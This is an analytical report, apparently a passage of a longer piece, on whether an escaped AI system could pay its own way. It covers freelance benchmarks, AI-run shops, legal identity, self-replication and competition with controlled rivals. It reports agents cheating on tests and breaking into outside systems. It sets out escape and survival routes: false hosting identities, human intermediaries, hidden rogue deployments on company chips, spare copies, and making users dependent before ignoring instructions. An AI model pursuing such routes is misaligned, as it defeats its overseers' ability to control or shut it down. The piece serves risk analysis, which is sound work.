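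etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports a lower cost from actual use. The AI agent running a shop in San Francisco cost about $20,000 in model fees over roughly five months, or about $130 a day, the pay for six hours of freelance work. But those fees bought access to a model on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic could end that access at any time. An unconstrained system would need its own copy of a model and a machine to run it on.

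The budget also depends on the system's size. A superintelligent system that fitted on one server could cover its costs with one or two average freelance projects a day. If it needed 1,000 servers, the rent alone would equal the pay for about 26,000 hours of freelance work a day, or the output of some 3,300 people working eight-hour days. It would need much better-paid work, and clients tend to ask more questions about who is doing the work when a contract is large.

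Treating shutdowns as an average daily cost makes sense only if some copy of the system survives and can start again. A system that exists as a single copy and faces a 1% daily risk of permanent shutdown has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, however much it earns.

### What freelance projects would bring in

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already sold, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and product designs. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

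The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up. The original agents could spend up to $30 on each project, while the newer ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also had a second agent that criticised their work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

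Based on these results, if clients paid only for work they accepted and the accepted projects were worth the average of $632.60, Fable 5 would earn roughly 15.8% of that amount, or $100, per attempt.

| Model | Share of projects accepted | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

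So Opus 4.8 would roughly break even if it spent its whole allowance every time, and the other two would lose money. All three might do better, because the $50 and $150 are limits and many projects presumably cost less. The fees also include the developer's profit, which a system running its own copy wouldn't pay. But half of the projects were worth $200 or less, and if Fable 5 succeeds mainly at projects worth $200, it earns only $32 an attempt.

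A system could earn more by taking only jobs it does well, or by discarding bad work before a client sees it. Both require it to judge its own work accurately, and the Center for AI Safety found that automated judgment is still poor. Its AI judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 8.3%. At most 44% of the work the judge passed was good enough, so clients would still have rejected most of it if Opus 4.8 had sent them everything the judge approved.

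The index leaves out most of the work of getting hired, because its projects come with a complete brief and involve no direct contact with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, warn that even high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession. A system supporting itself would also have to find clients, agree on a price, deal with complaints and get paid.

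Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tested six newer models on less tidy tasks, taken from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. These results concern existing models, however, and clients would probably accept nearly everything a superintelligent system delivered.

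Even perfect work can fetch a low price. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Competition from AI could push pay down further, and if pay halved, a system would have to sell twice as many hours to cover the same costs.

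In the same study, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. A system with no reputation would get work more easily in a market where clients look mostly at price, though it would also have less chance of charging more for better work.

### Shops run by AI agents

Running a business tests many abilities that the freelance projects leave out. Anthropic first tried this in 2025 with a small shop in its office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, helped stock it. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products and set the prices. It was good at finding suppliers, but customers talked it into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a man in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not have hired Claudius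 to run such a business.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and told it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Money-losing weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London.

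Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, which was less useful. The boss cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A system that checked its business decisions with a copy of itself might have the same problem.

The improved business still relied on people. Claudius had to ask a human before buying anything, and staff delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. They also stepped in when customers manipulated the agents. In one case an employee told the agents that an onion contract they were about to make would break American law. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that its machines' agents could ask staff to order or restock goods for a fee, so some of the human help had a price. But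 Anthropic's account doesn't give the cost of the models, so the profits don't show whether the shop could have paid for its own AI.

Simulations remove both the human help and the physical shop. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must handle late deliveries, refund requests and suppliers who try to cheat it. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a competitive version from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

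That is a good result for one vending machine, but it is only about $30 a day. A system renting the server in the example would need about 19 such machines to pay the rent, or 22 to cover the expected loss as well, and somebody would have to fill them.

Andon Labs has since given a real shop to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's models, with $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. After about five months, it had just over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000. That revenue was about equal to the cost of the AI alone, without counting stock, rent or staff.

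The real loss may be larger than the fall in the budget. If the takings went back into the same account, Luna had spent slightly less than $60,000. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. After rent and model fees, at most about $2,500 would have been left for all the stock and wages, so Andon Labs presumably paid some of the bills separately.

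Luna's mistakes were mostly ordinary. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts kept the job until Andon Labs prompted Luna to look the policy up. A more capable system would probably avoid such errors, but it would still have to pay rent on a shop, and many competent people lose money in retail.

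In September 2026, Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform on which AI agents can run businesses. The company had spent more than a year developing Pion on its own vending machines, shop, café and radio stations, which all run on it. The Russian article *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports that these businesses still lose money.

| Test | Financial result | What people provided |
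|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Lost money | Premises, stocking and deliveries |
| Project Vend, second phase | Few loss-making weeks | The same, plus approval of purchases and rescue from bad deals |
| Vending-Bench 2, competitive version | Average balance of $11,182 | The simulated market, but no help in running the business |
| Andon Market | Budget down by almost 40% in five months | Starting money, lease, legal employment of staff and oversight |

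AI agents running shops have made a profit without human support only in a simulation. Real shops have made money in some weeks with a lot of human support, and the one with the most complete accounts could barely cover its AI bill. On this evidence, existing agents could not support themselves by running shops. Selling digital work looks more promising for a future system because it needs no shelves or staff.

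### Contracts, bank accounts and identity checks

A system without an owner also lacks legal standing, so it can't own money or make a contract in its own name. It can't sue a client who refuses to pay, and because clients can't sue it either, careful ones may pay less or refuse to pay in advance.

A system without an owner would also have difficulty getting paid. Laws against money laundering require banks to verify who their customers are, and payment companies and freelance platforms often make similar checks. The system could hold cryptocurrency without a bank account, but most clients pay in ordinary money, and companies that exchange the two commonly ask for identification too.

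Hosting companies generally want a named customer with a valid means of payment, and their terms let them suspend accounts for fraud or abuse. A system that gave a false name might get an account, but it could lose it whenever someone checked again. This risk raises q, the daily chance of shutdown in the budget. If q rose from 1% to 5%, the expected daily loss would rise from $100 to $500, and the system would need to sell 49 hours of work a day instead of 31.

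A human intermediary could sign the contracts and hold the account. Andon Labs does this for the AI agent Luna. It signed the three-year lease and is the legal employer of the two full-time workers Luna hired (Fortune, 2026). When Luna recommended dismissing one of its workers, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna has a bank account to use because a company with a legal identity could open one.

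For a system without an owner, an intermediary would solve some problems and bring new ones. Suppose that a person lends their name in return for 20% of what the system takes in. To keep $676 a day, the system must now take in $845, and the intermediary gets $169. But the intermediary also controls the account and could simply keep everything in it. If the arrangement has a 1% chance of ending each day, it will last about 100 days on average, so an honest intermediary can expect about $16,900 in future payments. A selfish one would be tempted to steal once the account held more than that, and the system couldn't go to court to get the money back. (The proposed right for AI systems to sue would change this.)

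A system that depends on one intermediary to pay its hosting bill is not fully unconstrained, because that person can shut it off by not paying, even if they can't tell it what to do. The system could reduce this dependence by using several intermediaries in different countries, but each would want a share of its earnings, and each additional person might report it.

A controlled system selling the same work avoids nearly all of these costs. Its owner can sign contracts, open accounts and pass identity checks, and one company can do this for thousands of copies at once. Clients know whom to sue, which makes them more willing to pay in advance or share confidential files. The owner doesn't need to hide the system from its hosting company, so there is no expected loss from discovery.

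In the example, the controlled system needs to earn $576 a day to pay for its server, while the unconstrained system needs $845 to cover its server, the expected loss and the intermediary's share. The controlled system is cheaper unless the cost of control adds more than about 47% to its daily bill. These figures are invented, but the unconstrained system's disadvantage doesn't depend on how intelligent it is. Greater intelligence might help it hide or choose better intermediaries, but wouldn't give it a legal name.

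### Surviving a shutdown

Copying itself to other machines would make discovery less damaging to a system, because a spare copy could start again. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, examined whether agents that had escaped human control could acquire money and hardware, multiply, and resist efforts to shut them down.

METR researchers found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying and acquiring resources. They estimated that agents which captured 5% of the takings from one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they thought the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of agents. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR still gave lower priority to a specific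 test for this danger and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations.

METR's analysis described what sufficiently capable agents might do, and no existing agent had done it. Fraud also takes money rather than earning it, and an AI that lived on fraud would give banks and police a strong reason to look for it. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether a system could support itself by honest work.

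The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests measure some of the skills involved. They break self-replication into separate tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, and keeping a copy running. Success rates in these controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. In the first published results, from early 2025, models could rent cloud computers but had difficulty passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies.

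A system has to complete these steps in order, so its chance of completing them all is lower than its chance of completing any one. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A real attempt would also face people trying to stop it. But a system that could try again after each failure might eventually succeed if nobody noticed the early attempts.

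METR looked at more recent models in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal model. URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports that agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without the company's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

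An agent might attempt this even if it had no wish to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that training rewards models for pursuing a task by any available means, and extra computing power is useful for many tasks. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. A deployment hidden inside an AI company would use the company's chips and electricity, so it could run without earning anything until someone discovered it.

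AI agents reached outside systems without permission in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer. Agents also reached a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into systems during tests.

These agents were being tested or trained, and the companies developing them were paying for their hardware. The incidents are good evidence that current agents can get into other people's computers without authorisation, which is one ability a system would need to survive by taking resources. A system would have to do much more to support itself. It would have to run a copy of its own model outside the company and keep that copy supplied with computing power after the company stopped paying.

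## Whether it could keep its position against similar rivals

If an unconstrained system finds a way to pay its bills, companies with systems of similar ability can copy its products, undercut its prices and bid for the chips it runs on. Whether it keeps its position then depends largely on how fast it grows compared with them.

### How a difference in growth adds up

Let x be the size of one competitor divided by the combined size of all the others, measured in chips or in sales. If the competitor grows at a continuous rate g and the others at a continuous rate h, then after t years

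x(t) = x(0) × e^((g − h)t)

and the competitor's share of the total is x/(1 + x). A system with a 0.1% share has an x of 1/999. It reaches half of the total when x is 1, which takes ln(999)/(g − h) years. With an edge of 10 percentage points a year, that is about 69 years, and with an edge of 100 points, about 7.

| Starting share | Years to reach half with a 1-point edge | With a 10-point edge | With a 100-point edge |
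|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,382 | 138 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 691 | 69 | 7 |
| 1% | 460 | 46 | 5 |
| 10% | 220 | 22 | 2 |

A system that started a thousand times smaller, with a share of one in a million instead of 0.1%, would take only twice as long to reach half of the total. With a tenth of the edge, it would take ten times as long. Both figures assume that the edge lasts. An edge of 100 points that disappeared after seven weeks would raise a share of 0.1% to only about 0.114%. To get from 0.1% to half of the total in those seven weeks, the system would have to double relative to everyone else about every five days.

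Even keeping a constant share is hard when the industry is growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. A system that began with 1% of the chips and doubled its stock every year would have about 0.2% after three years. It could lose share this way without failing, since it would still have eight times as many chips as when it started.

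### What a system gains and loses by having no owner

An unconstrained system might grow faster than its rivals because it is more capable, because it is larger and so has lower costs per job, or because it avoids the cost of control. But it may have trouble with customers, insurers, hosting companies and the courts.

The figures below are invented. They show what two competitors might earn in a year on every $100 of hardware if each spends whatever is left on more hardware.

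| | Controlled system | Unconstrained system, equally capable | Unconstrained system with a capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $80 | $60 | $90 |
| Running costs | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Cost of control | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shutdowns, uninsured losses and unpaid bills | $0 | $15 | $15 |
| Left to reinvest | $40 | $15 | $45 |

If the unconstrained system and its rival are equally capable, the unconstrained system saves $10 on control but loses $35 in other ways. Its annual growth is 25 percentage points lower, so its size relative to its rival halves about every three years. If it has a lead that lets it sell 50% more, its annual growth is 5 points higher than its rival's, but it would still need 138 years to go from 0.1% to half of the total.

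The lead is also the most temporary item in the table. Suppose the rivals catch up after four months. The system's relative size would have grown by about 1.7% by then, but it would lose that gain within four weeks, because it would still lack a legal name and the customers it had lost.

The table assumes that both competitors grow only out of profit, which favors the unconstrained system. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. A system that can't own property can't sell shares, and a lender couldn't enforce a loan to it. If investors gave the controlled rival another $60 for each $100 of hardware, the rival would grow at 100% a year, and the unconstrained system would fall behind despite its capability lead.

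### Economies of scale

A large developer can spread the cost of research over many customers. If it spends $5 billion a year on research and does 500 billion jobs, research adds 1 cent to the cost of each job. For a rival that spends as much and does 5 billion jobs, it adds $1.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments. A system that escapes with a finished model benefits from those experiments without paying for them, but it has to pay for its own to develop a better model later.

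Size may also make research more productive. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Gundlach and co-authors, whose estimates Cunningham and colleagues report, find that this requirement falls by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 at small scale. At these rates, after three years a large developer would need about a sixteenth of the original computing power for the same result, and a small one almost a third.

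They also consider an extreme case, in which a model's capability C depends on the quality of the algorithms A and the training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T

A system with 10 units of compute gains nothing here from raising A above 10, however good its research is. That would be a serious limit on an escaped system with a few rented servers. But the pattern may have arisen because developers had a growing supply of chips and looked for algorithms that suited it, and a system short of chips would look for different algorithms.

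Customers' habits may also give established sellers an advantage. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who chose among language models and came to prefer the ones that had answered their questions correctly. Six models competed for 100 rounds, and then a seventh joined them for another 100. In one version the seventh model was Qwen3, the most accurate of them all, and in the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, whose accuracy was middling.

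Qwen3 took 36% of the questions in the second half when it arrived late, compared with 58% when it had been there from the start. DeepSeek V3.2 took almost the same share either way, 12.0% as a latecomer and 11.6% as an established model. Kim and colleagues suggest that a highly concentrated market is hard to enter, but DeepSeek's share was only about a percentage point below what its accuracy would predict. Arriving late more clearly hurt Qwen3, the best model, at least for a while. The experiment had ten simulated users who ignored price, so it is only weak evidence about real markets. It does suggest that a superior unconstrained system would need time to win customers, and a short lead may not give it enough.

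### How long capability leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven weeks*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

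These figures exaggerate how easily one company overtakes another, because they also include cases where a company's new model beats its own earlier one. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and its GPT-5 Pro scored 150.5 two months later. That difference may not be real, since Epoch AI's margins of error run from about 147 to 156 for GPT-5 and from about 147 to 157 for GPT-5 Pro. An index of tested models would also miss a much better model that a developer was keeping private.

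Still, no developer has turned a lead on this index into lasting dominance. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a system that escaped as the best in the world and never improved would probably lose first place within months and be about 14 points behind after a year, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

The escaped system would then compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and run. These models trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, or 8 points, for the first months of 2026.

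The lag may be longer than four months. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. More recent figures cover particular skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, and in October it put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open models, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, though Epoch AI has found gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

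About half a year after its escape, a system that had not improved would be competing with free models of equal ability. Anyone with enough chips could run one and give it instructions, and would have no development costs to recover. The escaped system could survive this competition only by improving as fast as the industry does, or by supporting itself by some means other than sales.

The lag also matters for a system that supports itself by theft, because it gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. But a weaker system can evidently still beat stronger defenders who are slow to update their software. In a test published in late October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks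 before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

### If AI research speeds itself up

All of these lags come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over AI research, the leader's better system might improve itself faster than its rivals' systems do, and the lead would grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that fully self-improving AI might also make people more likely to lose control.

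Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers or training compute. They call that self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

(a / r) × u × c > 1

Here a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and r is the growth rate of research effort. Their ratio, a/r, measures how much progress a given increase in effort produces. u is the proportional increase in research effort when AI scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

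Based on the available estimates, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so a/r is 1, and they put c at 6.5. The condition then requires u to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which must at least double research effort. Otherwise, new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and the acceleration fades.

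They estimate the actual value of u from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when Claude may not have made them any more productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point, well short of 15%. They therefore think the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

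This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues say. If the true gain was twofold, u is only about 4%. But in one of the estimates they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the latest models may be adding more. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

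In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If AI progress accelerated, short lags would matter far more. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a developer following the same path four months behind the leader is always about 5 points behind. If the pace became ten times as fast, the same four-month lag would mean a gap of 47 points. By comparison, 32 points separate GPT-5.5 Pro from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. During those four months, the leader might be able to do things that nobody else could defend against.

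Money can also widen the gap. A more capable system earns more money, which buys more chips to make the next system more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can happen within a single company even if the rest of the economy hardly changes. They think fairly small differences in skill between developers could lead to large differences in power.

Several things could stop the process early. Experiments and training need chips as well as ideas. AI may also speed up only some of the work. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI cuts one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only about doubles, and further gains have to come from the other. The acceleration might also be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A system that was the best in the world at those might still not be especially good at winning customers.

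Most of these bottlenecks would hurt an escaped system more than a large company, because the company has the chips to test its AI's ideas and the escaped system has only what it can rent or steal. Self-accelerating research is therefore more likely to help an unconstrained system if it begins as a large developer's leading system and still has the developer's hardware when the developer loses control of it.

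### Whether controlled systems can copy its strategy

Rivals don't have to be ahead of the unconstrained system to compete with it if they can copy whatever it does. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this the strategy-stealing assumption. He supposes that people with AI systems that serve them hold some of the world's resources and AI systems with other goals hold the rest. He assumes that for any strategy the second group could use to gain influence, people with equal resources could use a similar one. If so, people who start with 99% of the resources should end up with about 99% of the influence.

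The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, since an extra mark never does any harm. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The real world lacks this symmetry, and the mathematical results that Christiano drew on cover only special kinds of game. So the assumption is an unproven, rough guide to competition that he hoped people could make true.

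In the share formula, strategy-stealing makes the two growth rates equal, so shares stay constant. A system can't take over the economy by growing only as fast as its rivals, but it has a lasting niche if it keeps a 1% share of a growing economy. Sceptics who think it would disappear need to show that it would grow more slowly than its rivals. The lost customers and missing investors might slow its growth, since an unconstrained system can't copy strategies that require a signature or a bank account.

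Even if rivals take months to copy its methods, the unconstrained system could gain share only slowly. Suppose that once a year it finds a new trick that lets it grow 30 percentage points faster, and that its rivals copy each trick after four months. Its growth advantage would average 10 percentage points, so it would still need 69 years to increase its share from 0.1% to half.

Christiano himself listed many ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that people may be able to make AI serve them only by making it slower or less capable. Their systems then couldn't carry out the same strategies equally well.

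Some strategies also work for only one side. People need food and clean air, and an AI system doesn't, so it can gain from a famine or an epidemic that people could never use against it. Suppose the system has 1% of all resources, and an attack destroys half of what people have and a tenth of what it has. The system ends up poorer, but its share of what remains rises to about 1.8%. If people copied the attack, they would only do themselves more damage.

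People may also fail to use available strategies. They obey laws and customs, quarrel among themselves, and may not understand a clever plan well enough to approve it. Some care little about the distant future and would rather spend their resources than build up influence. Some may also hand their resources to an AI that doesn't serve them because they think it's a good idea at the time.

These failures are much more serious in a struggle for power than in ordinary commerce. A company that sees a rival making money from automated bookkeeping can offer the same service, whatever its views on the distant future, so a system that stays within the law probably can't keep a commercial idea to itself for long. The assumption looks weakest for a system willing to use violence or fraud, because its controlled rivals would have to defend against its methods instead of copying them.

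The assumption also offers no protection if one unconstrained system is already far ahead of everyone, or if nobody has built a controlled system of similar ability, because no one with equal resources would then exist to do the copying.

### Starting resources and decisive advantage

Hoel argues that intelligence can't make up for a bad enough starting position. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he assumes for the sake of argument an AI a hundred times smarter than a person at everything people do. If that AI had to play chess with only its king and pawns against a full set, he says, even a weak player would beat it.

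His second example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. Hoel thinks the best human players could consistently beat a superintelligent opponent that started 30 seconds late. It might think a hundred times faster, but its mines and factories would work no faster than theirs. In the real world, he says, a lone superintelligence would be like a player with a single worker on a map that its opponents' bases already cover. It would also face a world too chaotic to predict, since nobody, however clever, can reliably forecast next week's weather.

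The chess example is convincing for chess, where players can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns. In an economy, a small competitor can grow, and the share formula shows that a poor start then delays it but doesn't settle the outcome. StarCraft is a closer comparison because both sides grow, but a head start lasts there because the late player can't grow much faster than the early one. Hoel's argument therefore depends on factories, chip supplies and customers limiting a superintelligence's growth to roughly the pace of its rivals. That seems plausible for mines but much less so for software, which can copy itself in minutes if it has computers to run on.

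Unpredictability is also less of an obstacle than Hoel suggests. One of his readers commented that nobody needs to forecast the weather if their plan works in any weather. Another thought people would more likely hand the decisions to the AI, so it would not have to start from a weak position.

Bostrom, by contrast, discussed in *Superintelligence* (2014) the possibility that one project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let it dominate the world completely. He thought this depended on how long the leading project took to get its AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with how far behind its rivals were. If the change took days or weeks, probably only one project would be going through it at a time, but if it took many years, several would.

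Evidence about how long the change would take can help resolve this disagreement. Rivals about half a year behind could respond at every stage of a change that took five years, so Hoel's picture of one system facing many competitors would be roughly right. The newcomer's position would be worse than he described, because those competitors would include AI systems nearly as capable as it is. If the change took a month, the same rivals would be five months too late. The slower change looks more likely from present research, because the feedback does not yet seem to sustain itself, but the estimates are too rough to rule out the faster one.

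Even a fast change would not be enough for a decisive advantage if the leader also needed factories and power stations that take years to build. The advantage would then have to come from something that works with existing hardware, such as breaking into other people's computers or persuading people to cooperate.

Hoel's argument is about conquest, but a system could have a much more modest goal. The same reader who dismissed the weather objection pointed out that staying alive is much easier than conquering the world, and that a safe niche would bring an AI more benefit at less risk. A system with 0.1% of the world's chips could keep that share without any advantage over its rivals, as long as it grew as fast as they did.

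## Whether it could make its own niche

So far, the unconstrained system has competed for customers, chips and electricity that already exist. It might also create a place for itself by changing its surroundings.

### Niche construction

Niche construction, a term coined by the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee, is the process by which organisms change the conditions that decide which of them survive and breed. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, describe two requirements. The organism must significantly change its environment, and the change must affect which traits natural selection favours, in that organism or another. A beaver's dam meets both requirements because it turns a stream into a pond, and life in the pond then affects selection on the beavers' social behaviour and vulnerability to disease. The dam can outlast the beavers that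 built it, so later generations can inherit the pond.

This weakens any argument that relies on all the existing niches being occupied. Someone who surveyed a valley before beavers arrived might correctly conclude that its woods and running water had no room for an animal that lives in ponds, but beavers could still settle there by damming the stream to make a pond. The sceptics' fourth premise relies on this kind of survey, since it holds that a cheaper rival already exists in each market where a system might earn its costs.

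But a beaver has to build its dam before it has a pond, and other animals can then use the pond. A controlled rival could similarly move into a market that an unconstrained system had created. Laland and colleagues cite a model in which two consumers compete for one resource and niche construction affects whether they can coexist. The possibility of niche construction means that a list of existing niches can't settle whether an unconstrained system could find a place in the economy, but it doesn't show that the system would succeed in making a new one.

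### Dependence

A system could gain a secure place if its users lost the ability to do without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government in this way, without any AI seizing power.

In the economy, the process starts when firms let AI make decisions about investment and suppliers because it decides faster and better. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Workers who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it, and employers stop paying for the training. This is a form of niche construction, because using AI leaves fewer people who could take the work back and so gives the next firm even more reason to use it.

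Suppose a firm's AI system starts to ignore instructions, which costs the firm $2 million a year. If this happens in the first year, the old staff are still available and returning to them costs $1 million, which the firm recovers in six months. If it happens ten years later, the staff have gone and rebuilding the department would cost $50 million. The firm would need 25 years to recover that, so it probably puts up with the system.

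AI companies may be among the first to reach this position. If Anthropic's engineers are right that AI has quadrupled their productivity, a company that gave up its AI while its rivals kept theirs would lose most of its output. But the engineers estimated how much AI helps them, not whether the company could stop using it.

The firm in the example has a third choice, which is to buy a competitor's AI. If that costs $3 million, the firm recovers the money in 18 months. A firm's dependence on AI therefore doesn't protect any particular system. To be protected, a system would have to make itself hard to replace, perhaps by keeping the firm's records in a form no other system could use.

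A whole society would find it harder to change course than a single firm would. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have had to look after their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They compare a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil revenue and has less need to please its people. The government funded by AI companies would also lose most of its income if it switched the AI off. Using the state to protect people from the economy could make matters worse, because people who depended on government payments would have less power over the government.

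*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for ten years, firms would have time to find out which decisions they wanted to take back from AI, and schools would have time to train people to make them.

A system that takes this route is controlled at the start, and it may follow instructions throughout. Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from what people want even if each AI system did what its users asked. Such a system becomes unconstrained only if it stops following instructions when people depend on it too much to switch it off.

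### Attachment

People may also keep a system running because they are fond of it. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Thousands of people protested within hours, and one student told the company's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

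*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts that used the protest's hashtag on X over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for instance as a friend or companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how most users felt. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that it had restored the model after feedback from "a subset" of its paying users, which suggests that a small group of users can save a model if they care enough about it.

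The group kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for only six months. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, saying that just 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts about the model from August 2025 to March 2026. The Free Press Journal reported that a petition to keep it had gathered more than 20,000 signatures, but this time OpenAI did not give way. On 17 February it also stopped offering outside developers the ChatGPT version of the model, though they could still use an older version.

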